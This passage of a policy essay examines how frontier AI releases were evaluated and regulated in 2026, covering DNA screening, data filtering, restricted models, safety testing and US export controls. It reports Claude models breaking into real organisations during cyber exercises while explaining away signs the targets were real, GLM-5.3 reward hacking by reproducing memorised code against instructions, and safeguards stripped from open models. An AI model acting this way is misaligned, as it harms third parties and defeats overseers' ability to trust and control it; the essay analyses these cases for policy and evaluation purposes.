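- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines must refuse any job that a verified scanner has not authorised, except for limited offline use under NIST-verified conditions. This partly provides the built-in locks that Shevlane cited in 2022. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years, even if only one of its researchers was at fault.

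Reporting suspicious orders may be as important as blocking them. A customer whose order is declined can try another company, but if companies also tell the FBI, each attempt increases the chance that someone investigates.

The policy's main gap is that it doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for scanning. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王方, 2026) reports that Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, worries that someone could split an order across several suppliers so that none of them sees all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that the policy doesn't cover the many benchtop machines already in use, and that scientists can alter DNA without ordering it. NIST has also taken on a lot of work without an assured budget.

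Partial coverage can give much less protection than the percentage implies. If 80% of suppliers scan their orders, an attacker who picks a supplier at random has an 80% chance of being checked, but one who knows which suppliers don't scan can avoid checks completely. For this reason, the funder Sentinel Bio wants at least some uncertainty about which suppliers would let an order through. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets that as a goal for 2030, along with scanning and customer checks at more than 80% of suppliers.

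Both houses of Congress have bills that would go further, and NTI wants them merged into one law that covers every supplier. The bills have unusually broad support. An open letter reposted by HEAL Security calls for mandatory scanning of DNA orders, and its backers include the heads of the major AI companies, AI sceptics and safety organisations. People who disagree about open weights can agree on scanning DNA orders because it doesn't restrict anyone's model. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules may also influence foreign sellers who want American customers.

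### Leaving the knowledge out of the model

DNA scanning doesn't remove any knowledge from the model, and users of open weights can remove its refusals. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes a Chinese open model that, with its safeguards removed, answered a researcher's request for help in starting a pandemic. MacCarthy doesn't report whether the answer was correct, so the example is better evidence that refusals can be removed than that the model is dangerous.

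A developer can instead try to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*, using models with 6.9 billion parameters. Before training, they searched the data for documents containing certain terms, then removed those that a classifier flagged as being about dangerous biology. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

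The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by further training the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of this training on 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier safeguards withstood. Filtering leaves far less for an attacker to uncover than refusal training, which teaches a model not to use knowledge that remains in its weights.

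The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. An attacker could find and supply the right papers, and a model with a search tool might find them itself. The experiment also used small models. GLM-5.3 has more than 100 times as many parameters, and a model of that size might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology. Filtering therefore seems useful mainly for making casual or unskilled misuse harder.

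Filtering suits biology better than computer security. Much of the dangerous biological knowledge is in a fairly small specialist literature, so a developer can remove it and keep the rest of the subject. The ability to write exploits comes largely from general programming skill, which customers want, so a developer can't easily filter it out.

Before OpenAI released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it trained the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to biological threats and let it browse the web (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level of biological risk. It might have added slightly to what people could already do in biology with open models. OpenAI used these results in deciding to publish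 the weights.

Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of test for open weights. But OpenAI was judging its own product, and small increases from one open model to the next can add up. The tests also took place at a computer, where AI seems to help much more than in a laboratory, so they may exaggerate the practical danger. The result gives little reassurance about the much stronger open models of late 2026, which would need the same kind of testing.

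### A restricted model for biologists

On 16 April 2026, two days after introducing GPT-5.4-Cyber, OpenAI announced a second restricted model. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes a model for work such as drug discovery, genomics and protein engineering. At first, only approved organisations in the United States could use it. They had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse, and limit the model to approved staff in secure systems. Since 11 September, it has been open to eligible organisations worldwide. OpenAI's cyber programme is less strict because it also accepts individuals.

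Restricting access to GPT-Rosalind may withhold less capability than it appears to. The model beat OpenAI's general model, GPT-5.4, on only six of 11 research tasks. If the general model is nearly as good at most biology, its filters matter more than the vetting of GPT-Rosalind's users. GPT-Rosalind did have clear strengths, though. In a test with unpublished RNA sequences, the best of its ten attempts at a prediction task ranked above the 95th percentile of 57 earlier scores by human experts.

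Vetting organisations also makes sense in biology because serious research already takes place in institutions with safety officers and controlled laboratories. Few people develop vaccines at home, whereas a talented teenager can do useful security work there. The harder cases are small or foreign laboratories. A vaccine team in Kenya could not have used GPT-Rosalind before September. If it had turned to Claude Fable 5 from June onward, that model's filters would have sent most of the team's biology questions to an older model.

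## What evidence can show that a model is safe to release?

Showing that a model is dangerous is much easier than showing that it is safe. One working exploit proves that a model can write exploits, while a hundred failures may only mean that the testers chose bad settings or stopped too early. A developer who wants to base a release decision on evidence therefore has to combine tests of the model's abilities and safeguards, trials with people, incident reports, and checks by outsiders. Collecting this evidence can also do harm. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies during tests in which they were meant to attack invented ones.

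### Tests of ability

A capability evaluation is most informative when the model fails part of it. Cheng and colleagues explain that in April 2026 no public exploit-writing benchmark was difficult enough for Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic had the model search real software for unknown flaws and attack them. The results were vivid, but they gave outsiders no score to compare with other models' scores.

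Researchers published two harder benchmarks over the following month or so. On one, ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw in 157 tasks and the older Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 15. An easier test on which both models scored nearly full marks would have hidden this tenfold difference. Harder tests also become too easy quickly. Anthropic updated its own test of attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency, and Mythos Preview broke all 12, so the test can hardly show whether a later model is stronger. The funder Open Philanthropy had argued earlier that the field urgently needed more demanding tests of AI agents.

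The score also depends on what counts as success. Mythos Preview captured the target in 226 ExploitGym tasks if attacks through an unintended flaw count too. Counting only attacks through the intended flaw gives a lower figure, which is better for measuring a particular skill. The higher figure seems more relevant to a release decision, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

Models can also reach the right answer by breaking the rules. Irregular had already found that GLM-5.3 often relied on its memory of open-source code to spot planted flaws. Pogorelec reports that in a separate test, the firm explicitly forbade the model to output code from memory, but GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so, word for word, and used the code to get correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, which means getting credit for a result while evading the point of the task. A tester who looked only at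 the answers would overrate the model's skill at finding new flaws. The tester would also miss that the model ignores restrictions, which matters to anyone planning to deploy it on their own network.

### Tests of safeguards

To test safeguards, a developer asks people or other models to get past them. One success proves that a weakness exists. If every attempt fails, the result only limits how large the weakness can be. For n independent attempts that all fail, the highest success rate p that remains plausible (at the usual 95% level) is given by

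(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3 / n

After 300 failed attacks, the true success rate could still be as high as 1%, and at that rate an attacker who tries 1,000 times would succeed about ten times. That limit also applies only to the kinds of attack the testers thought of. These weaknesses are tolerable for a closed model because the developer can keep testing after release and change the filters.

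With open weights, people may use a different model from the one the developer tested. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, describe how, after a developer evaluates and releases a model, others retrain it, merge it with other models or build it into agents. Nobody has to evaluate these modified versions before using them. They cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. Users also sometimes weaken a model's safeguards by accident when they adapt it to a new job, according to Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*.

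The best substitute is for the developer to build the most harmful copy it can and test that, as OpenAI did before releasing gpt-oss-120b. This gives some idea of how harmful the worst copy could be with the methods known at the time, but it can't cover methods that people invent after the release.

### Trials with people and incident reports

Tests of a model alone leave out the person who would misuse it. A trial with human users measures directly how much the model helps them, but it needs a lot of people when success is rare. If 5% of beginners could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI and 10% could with it, researchers would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The biology trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each.

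Trials are also slow, so a company that waited for one before every release would always be testing an old model. They are more useful for interpreting the results of quicker tests. For example, the biology results suggest that success on problems at a computer overstates how much AI helps a beginner in a laboratory.

Incident reports cover what went wrong, including things no tester imagined. But somebody has to notice the incident and be willing to report it. When Anthropic's models broke into three organisations, the two that Anthropic reached had not detected anything. A small number of reports is therefore weak evidence that few incidents happened.

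### The four Claude incidents

Anthropic found those break-ins when an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July led it to search its own test records for similar cases. It disclosed three in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and in August it found a fourth in records that the first search had missed.

All four happened in exercises built by Irregular. The model had to break into an invented company's machine and retrieve hidden information. It was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it access, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed. The models ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public products, which is standard when testers want to measure full ability.

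| Model | What it did to real systems | How it treated signs that they were real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has studied this case less closely |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared a name with the invented target and took credentials and user data | Recognised that the company was real, and continued in all four runs |
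| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database | Explained the signs away and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Misread the signs for most of the run, then stopped when it realised |

Mythos 5 made the most effort. It needed an account to publish its package, an email address to open the account, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried to find money for a phone number, failed, and eventually found a free email service that didn't require one.

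In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had written that they thought they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had revised this view. Researchers edited the evidence Mythos 5 saw and restarted it from various points in the record. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model mentioned possible harm more often but behaved much the same. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the preceding history were much more likely to recognise a real system.

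Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. This weakens the reasoning a model writes down as it works, which is an important kind of safety evidence. An automated monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, but about half when researchers removed the reasoning and showed it only the actions and their results.

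Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this serious, which may partly be because it was rare. The first search covered 141,006 runs and found six with break-ins, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only a 4% chance of containing one. But such runs are more common under some conditions than others. When the UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). An audit that tested the right conditions could therefore have found the problem in an afternoon, even if audits that didn't could have missed it for months.

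Anthropic has since added an imitation of these exercises to its tests. Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. That is an improvement, but 33% is still high, and the result is hard to interpret because Mythos 5.1 did harm only when its output described its surroundings as fake, which they were. The test doesn't show how often it would misidentify a real network as fake.

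These incidents mean that testers need to isolate their systems as carefully as the developer isolates its own, but they are not a reason to test less. Without testing, Mythos 5 would have been just as reckless, and Anthropic would have known less about it. As a precaution, the UK institute no longer gives models internet access as standard, and Anthropic now has requirements for partners who test unreleased models without safeguards. Such precautions make the tests less realistic and may exclude small laboratories that can't afford them, which would leave even more of the work to a few firms. Irregular, for example, already tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic and produced some of the best evidence on GLM-5.3.

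The filters on Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents that Anthropic studied closely, so ordinary customers never used the model in this unfiltered state. Downloaded models come without such filters, so testing an unfiltered model for recklessness matters more for open releases than for closed ones.

### How much evidence is enough?

Researchers disagree about whether rules on AI should wait for better evidence. Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in the *Science* article *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, argue that policy should rest on scientific evidence and also produce more of it. They want governments to encourage evaluations before release, require more openness from developers, and protect outside researchers who look for faults. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, warn that a high standard of proof can delay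 action until the harm has happened. They point to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which used calls for more evidence to put off regulation.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest, since Casper and colleagues also want rules that bring out evidence. The remaining dispute is over who bears the risk until that evidence arrives. Mythos Preview is a good test case because people had to judge it in April with little evidence and could check their judgement a few months later.

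In April, the evidence Anthropic offered about Mythos was mostly examples. The model had turned a set of Firefox flaws into 181 working attacks, compared with two for the company's previous best model. Security contractors had checked 198 of its findings and agreed with its severity ratings 89% of the time. Schneier on Security's *Mythos Sets the World on Edge* called this "a highlight reel" and mainly criticized Anthropic for not publishing a false alarm rate. Other models that found nearly every real bug had also reported convincing but nonexistent bugs in code that was already fixed. Experts would still have to sort the output of a model like that, so it would be less useful to an unskilled attacker.

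Outside reviewers later confirmed nearly all the findings they examined, so imaginary bugs were a smaller problem than the essay suggested. By May, however, reviewers had agreed with only 62% of the high or critical severity ratings they had checked. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaws, but the April figure was clearly too favorable.

ExploitBench and ExploitGym then confirmed the jump in exploit-writing. In one case, the model built a highly reliable exploit by a method that human specialists had dismissed as too complicated. Anthropic itself ran the Claude models on ExploitBench, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and records.

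Other facts emerged only once people used the model. No benchmark could have shown that volunteer maintainers would have time to repair only a small fraction of the flaws it found. The restriction kept Mythos Preview from criminals, so nobody could observe how they would use it. All restrictions have this problem, because preventing more misuse leaves less evidence that they were needed.

Casper and colleagues' position is stronger for the first few weeks, because anyone who insisted on evidence of actual harm would have had to release the model to get it. The working exploits were still good evidence of the model's ability, so Anthropic was not guessing. After that, Bommasani and colleagues' position is stronger. Within seven weeks, two independent benchmarks and a large sample of reviewed findings made it possible to discuss particular abilities rather than the whole model. A temporary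 restriction seems easiest to defend when the developer has to use the time to produce evidence that others can check. It still needs an end date, because the developer could always run more tests.

### Evaluators inside the company

Most published evidence about closed models comes from the companies that sell them. Amodei concedes that developers "are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found parts of Anthropic's 186-page August 2026 report alarming but was glad to have it, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

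Outside reviewers can test that presumption a little. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger that the company's models might automate AI research. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But a reviewer of a finished report still depends on what the company put in it.

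In September, Amodei proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies, with roughly the access that employees have. He compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing the final version just before release is not enough:

- a misaligned model can do damage inside the company long before it goes on sale
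- much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model
- a model may notice that it is in a test and behave differently

The attack on Hugging Face fits the first of these, since it happened during development. Apollo hopes to do this kind of work, so it would benefit if people accepted the conclusion, but the reasoning looks sound.

Anthropic made its first arrangement in October. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal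 was justified. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has begun talks with Hugging Face, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

An outside assessment can give readers conclusions they can't check, as happened with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November. METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The stated reason was to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

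The assessment exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, the company said publicly that AI was making its research much faster, but not yet twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just under two and described a higher true figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The public statement wasn't false, but it hid how close the estimate was to two. Outsiders would not have known this without someone who could read both versions.

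*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. In his view, METR also has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

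The last point is the strongest. Embedded evaluators can find out whether a company is telling the truth, and can embarrass it if it isn't, but nothing obliges the company to hold back a model they consider unsafe. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of a federal law, which could at least stop a company from dismissing them. The social ties are a problem common to any small field, and having several evaluators from different backgrounds would reduce it.

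Outsiders still need such access when a model's weights are open. They can test a downloaded model as much as they like, which nobody outside Anthropic can do with Mythos 5. But they can't tell from the file how the developer trained the model, what went wrong in earlier versions, or which test results the developer left out.

### From test results to a decision

Even good evidence doesn't decide anything until somebody says how much risk is acceptable. An earlier example used a threshold of 10%: if wrongly releasing a dangerous model costs nine times as much as wrongly restricting a harmless one, restriction is the better bet above that probability. Test results change the probability. If q is the chance that a model is dangerous before a test, m is the share of dangerous models that the test misses, and c is the share of harmless models that pass, then

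chance of danger after a pass = (q × m) / (q × m + (1 − q) × c)

Suppose q is 20% and c is 95%. If the test misses 30% of dangerous models, a pass lowers the chance of danger to about 7%, and the developer can release the model. If the test misses 60%, a pass lowers the chance only to about 14%, which is still too high for release. Passing a second test that also misses 60% would lower it to about 9%, but only if the two tests have different blind spots. Repeating the same kind of test adds very little. Nobody knows the miss rate, m, for today's tests, though the Claude incidents suggest that it isn't small.

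This is a reason to want many different evaluators, and an April essay on Schneier on Security proposed something similar. It called for independent auditing coordinated between countries, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers, but it didn't ask Anthropic to release Mythos Preview widely. It also recommended access for specialists in fields such as medical devices and industrial control systems. Mythos would probably do worst on such unfamiliar software on its own, but an attacker who knew the field could supply what the model lacked, and fifty large companies might never test for that combination.

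The proposal would give defenders less than open weights would, since most of them would receive figures rather than a model. But publishing false alarm rates requires few resources and doesn't help attackers much, so there seems to be no good reason to withhold them.

Other proposals tie levels of access to the evidence. Özcan and colleagues want developers to open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can manage its risks, with more openness for models shown to be safer. Toh and Jain describe three tiers in more detail.

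| Tier | Who may use the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1: learning | Anyone, even anonymously | Open |
| 2: exploration | Researchers, businesses and developers, with stricter identity checks and monitoring for stronger models | Open or restricted |
| 3: frontier | Vetted organisations with an approved purpose | Not available for public download |

They judge a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its declared use and safety record. The strictest result decides:

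tier = the highest of the four ratings

Even a model offered to schools would be in Tier 3 if it were good enough at writing exploits. Toh and Jain would have an independent body decide each model's tier, because legislators are slow and nobody checks developers who rate their own models.

The rule is clear, and it stops a developer from using a harmless purpose to excuse a dangerous ability, but it may restrict far too much. Autonomy is rated from 0 to 4, and a system at level 3 works for long periods with authority to act on the outside world. Many programming agents already do that, so their rating would push them towards the tier reserved for vetted organisations. Autonomy also depends as much on the software around a model as on the model itself. ARTEX turned ordinary models into hacking agents without changing their weights, so an evaluator who rated only the model would have missed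 the danger.

Under Toh and Jain's scheme, no evidence could justify releasing a frontier model with open weights. Özcan and colleagues leave open the possibility that evidence could, which seems better because a strong model might one day have safeguards that survive retraining. The practical difference is small at present. GLM-5.3 would probably have failed under both schemes, since simple techniques got past its safeguards most of the time.

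Without some authority to apply the rules, neither scheme would have stopped Z.AI from publishing the model. Özcan and colleagues observed in 2025 that one company could, after hardly any evaluation, freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous to open. Their example was Meta, which had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

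## Who may block a release, and on what grounds?

No US law clearly establishes who may stop a company from releasing an AI model. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's models off the market anyway, under export rules it had never before applied to the use of a model. State laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Proposals for a federal power differ on who must prove what. Some would keep a model off the market until it passes a test, while a bill circulated by Anthropic would require the government to show a court that catastrophe is imminent. None of these powers could recall open weights after publication.

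### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). It told several agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government secrets, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it, and would choose those partners with the government. The order said that nothing in the section containing these measures authorised a mandatory licence for releasing a model.

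Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the weeks before, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Then the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past the safeguards.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that he described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government gave the company only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws.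 In Anthropic's later tests, weaker models found the same flaws, which supports the company's view of the danger but doesn't show whether it refused a reasonable request.

The Commerce Department's letter, which arrived on Friday 12 June, required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. Rozenshtein points out that controls on foreign staff could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

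On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 vetted American institutions regained access to the model, while the public still had no access to Fable 5, which had far stronger safeguards. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government trusted the vetting of users more than it trusted Fable 5's safeguards.

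Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. DW reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter cited Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its strongest models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

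### The export control letter

Export controls limit what may leave a country. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls that Anthropic faced. To act quickly, BIS can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter saying that it now needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that BIS has often used such letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. A letter covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

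The letter gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a rule about items that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for concern about those services, but it knows of no precedent for using that concern to require a licence for foreigners from every country.

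It's also unclear whether using a model counts as exporting it. If an engineer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, she receives an answer, but the weights stay on the server. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it.

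If the engineer is a Canadian visiting San Francisco, Commerce has to rely on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that answering a question releases the model's technology. Commerce might reply that a user could train a rival model on the answers. The essay counters that the rule exempts compiled programs, even though a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct their source code.

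Before the letter became public, Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, suggested a different argument, that a model's answer might itself be controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. This argument seems better because it concerns the output that could do harm. But it would support controls only on outputs such as exploits, and the letter covered both models in full, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets.

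Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which restored Legion's access but did not settle the extent of Commerce's powers.

### No published standard

The most common criticism was that nobody outside the negotiations knew the rules. Maldonado (2026) notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that private letters ended the dispute and that the government published no standard for what triggered the controls or what satisfied officials. The government already had people who could test models, but according to Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent*, it had no published rule for which test results lead to which restrictions.

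Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, wrote on LinkedIn that the episode showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking". CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that he considered the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed but predictable. A published standard would also have helped outsiders judge whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly. The Pentagon had been in a public fight with the company since February, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities.

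Maldonado proposes a process like the one for software flaws. The government would privately tell the company about a bypass of its safeguards and set a deadline for repairing them. If the repair failed, officials could first restrict the dangerous behaviour, then limit the model to vetted users. The company would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, also wants remedies in proportion to the problem.

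This would probably have worked better in June. Anthropic needed less than three weeks to add a classifier, and leaving Fable 5 on sale in the meantime would have added little risk if weaker models could do the same work. But three weeks could be far too long if someone found a technique that unlocked all of a model's hacking abilities. A good process would include an emergency power to switch a model off, with a short time limit and a duty to publish the reasons as soon as it was safe to do so.

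Maldonado would also make the government show, before restricting a closed American model, that open or foreign models don't already offer the same capability. This test applies the idea of marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already available. Under it, officials would have found it hard to restrict exploit-writing at the level of Claude Mythos Preview after 28 August, when anyone could download GLM-5.3. But if every developer can cite someone else's model, the government can't restrict any model for a capability that the strongest open release already has. Tech Policy Press adds that a government waiting for proof that a capability is new may act too late.

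### Voluntary reviews

The government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners before any wider release, rather than issuing another order like the one in June. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed and began a limited preview on 26 June, but in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) it objected to making such a process the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users.

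GPT-5.6 went on general sale on 9 July, after testing by CAISI and meetings with officials. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said the June executive order bars mandatory licensing, but the order states only that one of its sections doesn't authorise a licensing requirement. It therefore leaves Commerce's powers under export law unchanged. After what happened to Anthropic, companies have good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

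On 4 August officials showed leading AI companies the voluntary framework that the order had called for, but decided not to publish it. The framework reportedly covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. A source told Nolan that the framework does not clearly define either condition. The reported terms would also limit use of a model by the developer's own staff during the review.

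Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). The government may have good reasons to keep its test questions secret, since developers could train on them and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons don't apply to the deadlines, the appeals process or the list of officials who make the decision. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a coalition of left- and right-wing groups that wants the framework published. The White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

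The framework apparently leaves out open-weight models. Smaller developers might welcome less scrutiny, but some told Nolan that customers could come to prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval. The exemption is hard to defend on security grounds, because nobody can withdraw an open model after its release.

### Grounds in other laws and bills

State laws give officials more information about models without making companies ask permission to release them. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for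 a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois passed the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028.

These laws can still influence a release. SB 53 lets California fine a developer that breaks its own published framework, so a company that promises to withhold dangerous models can be penalized for releasing one. But the company writes the framework itself and may keep it vague. Incident reports arrive only after something has gone wrong, which is too late to recall open weights.

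| Rule or proposal | What could stop a release |
|---|---|
| Export control letter of June 2026 | Commerce decides that foreign access needs a licence |
| Executive order of June 2026 | Nothing in the order itself, because the review is voluntary |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | No general approval before release; the laws rely mainly on disclosure, incident reports and, in Illinois, audits |
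| Bill circulated by Anthropic | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Just Security proposal | The model fails a required safety test |

Anthropic's bill became public in October, when Politico published a confidential draft that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already before Congress and objected that evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic said was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

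The draft's test for blocking a model is stricter than the "unacceptable risks" standard Amodei proposed in June, because a risk can be unacceptable without being imminent. A model that taught a trained biologist how to make a pathogen might cause no deaths for two years, so a judge could agree that it was dangerous and still find that the government had not met the test.

The standard of proof also affects which models are blocked. If a court blocks a model only when it is more likely than not to be dangerous, a model with a 30% chance of being dangerous would go on sale, even though restriction became the better choice at 10% in the earlier example. Going to court would still have given Anthropic an independent judge who could ask to see the evidence, which it lacked in June. Congress could keep the court and lower the threshold.

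### A test that every model must pass

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes that developers should have to show that every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or foreign, passes tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control before it enters the US market. Regulators could withdraw a model later if further testing revealed a problem. An industry body under government supervision could run the tests, as Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has suggested, or auditors vetted by CAISI could run them, as a bill called the Great American AI Act proposes.

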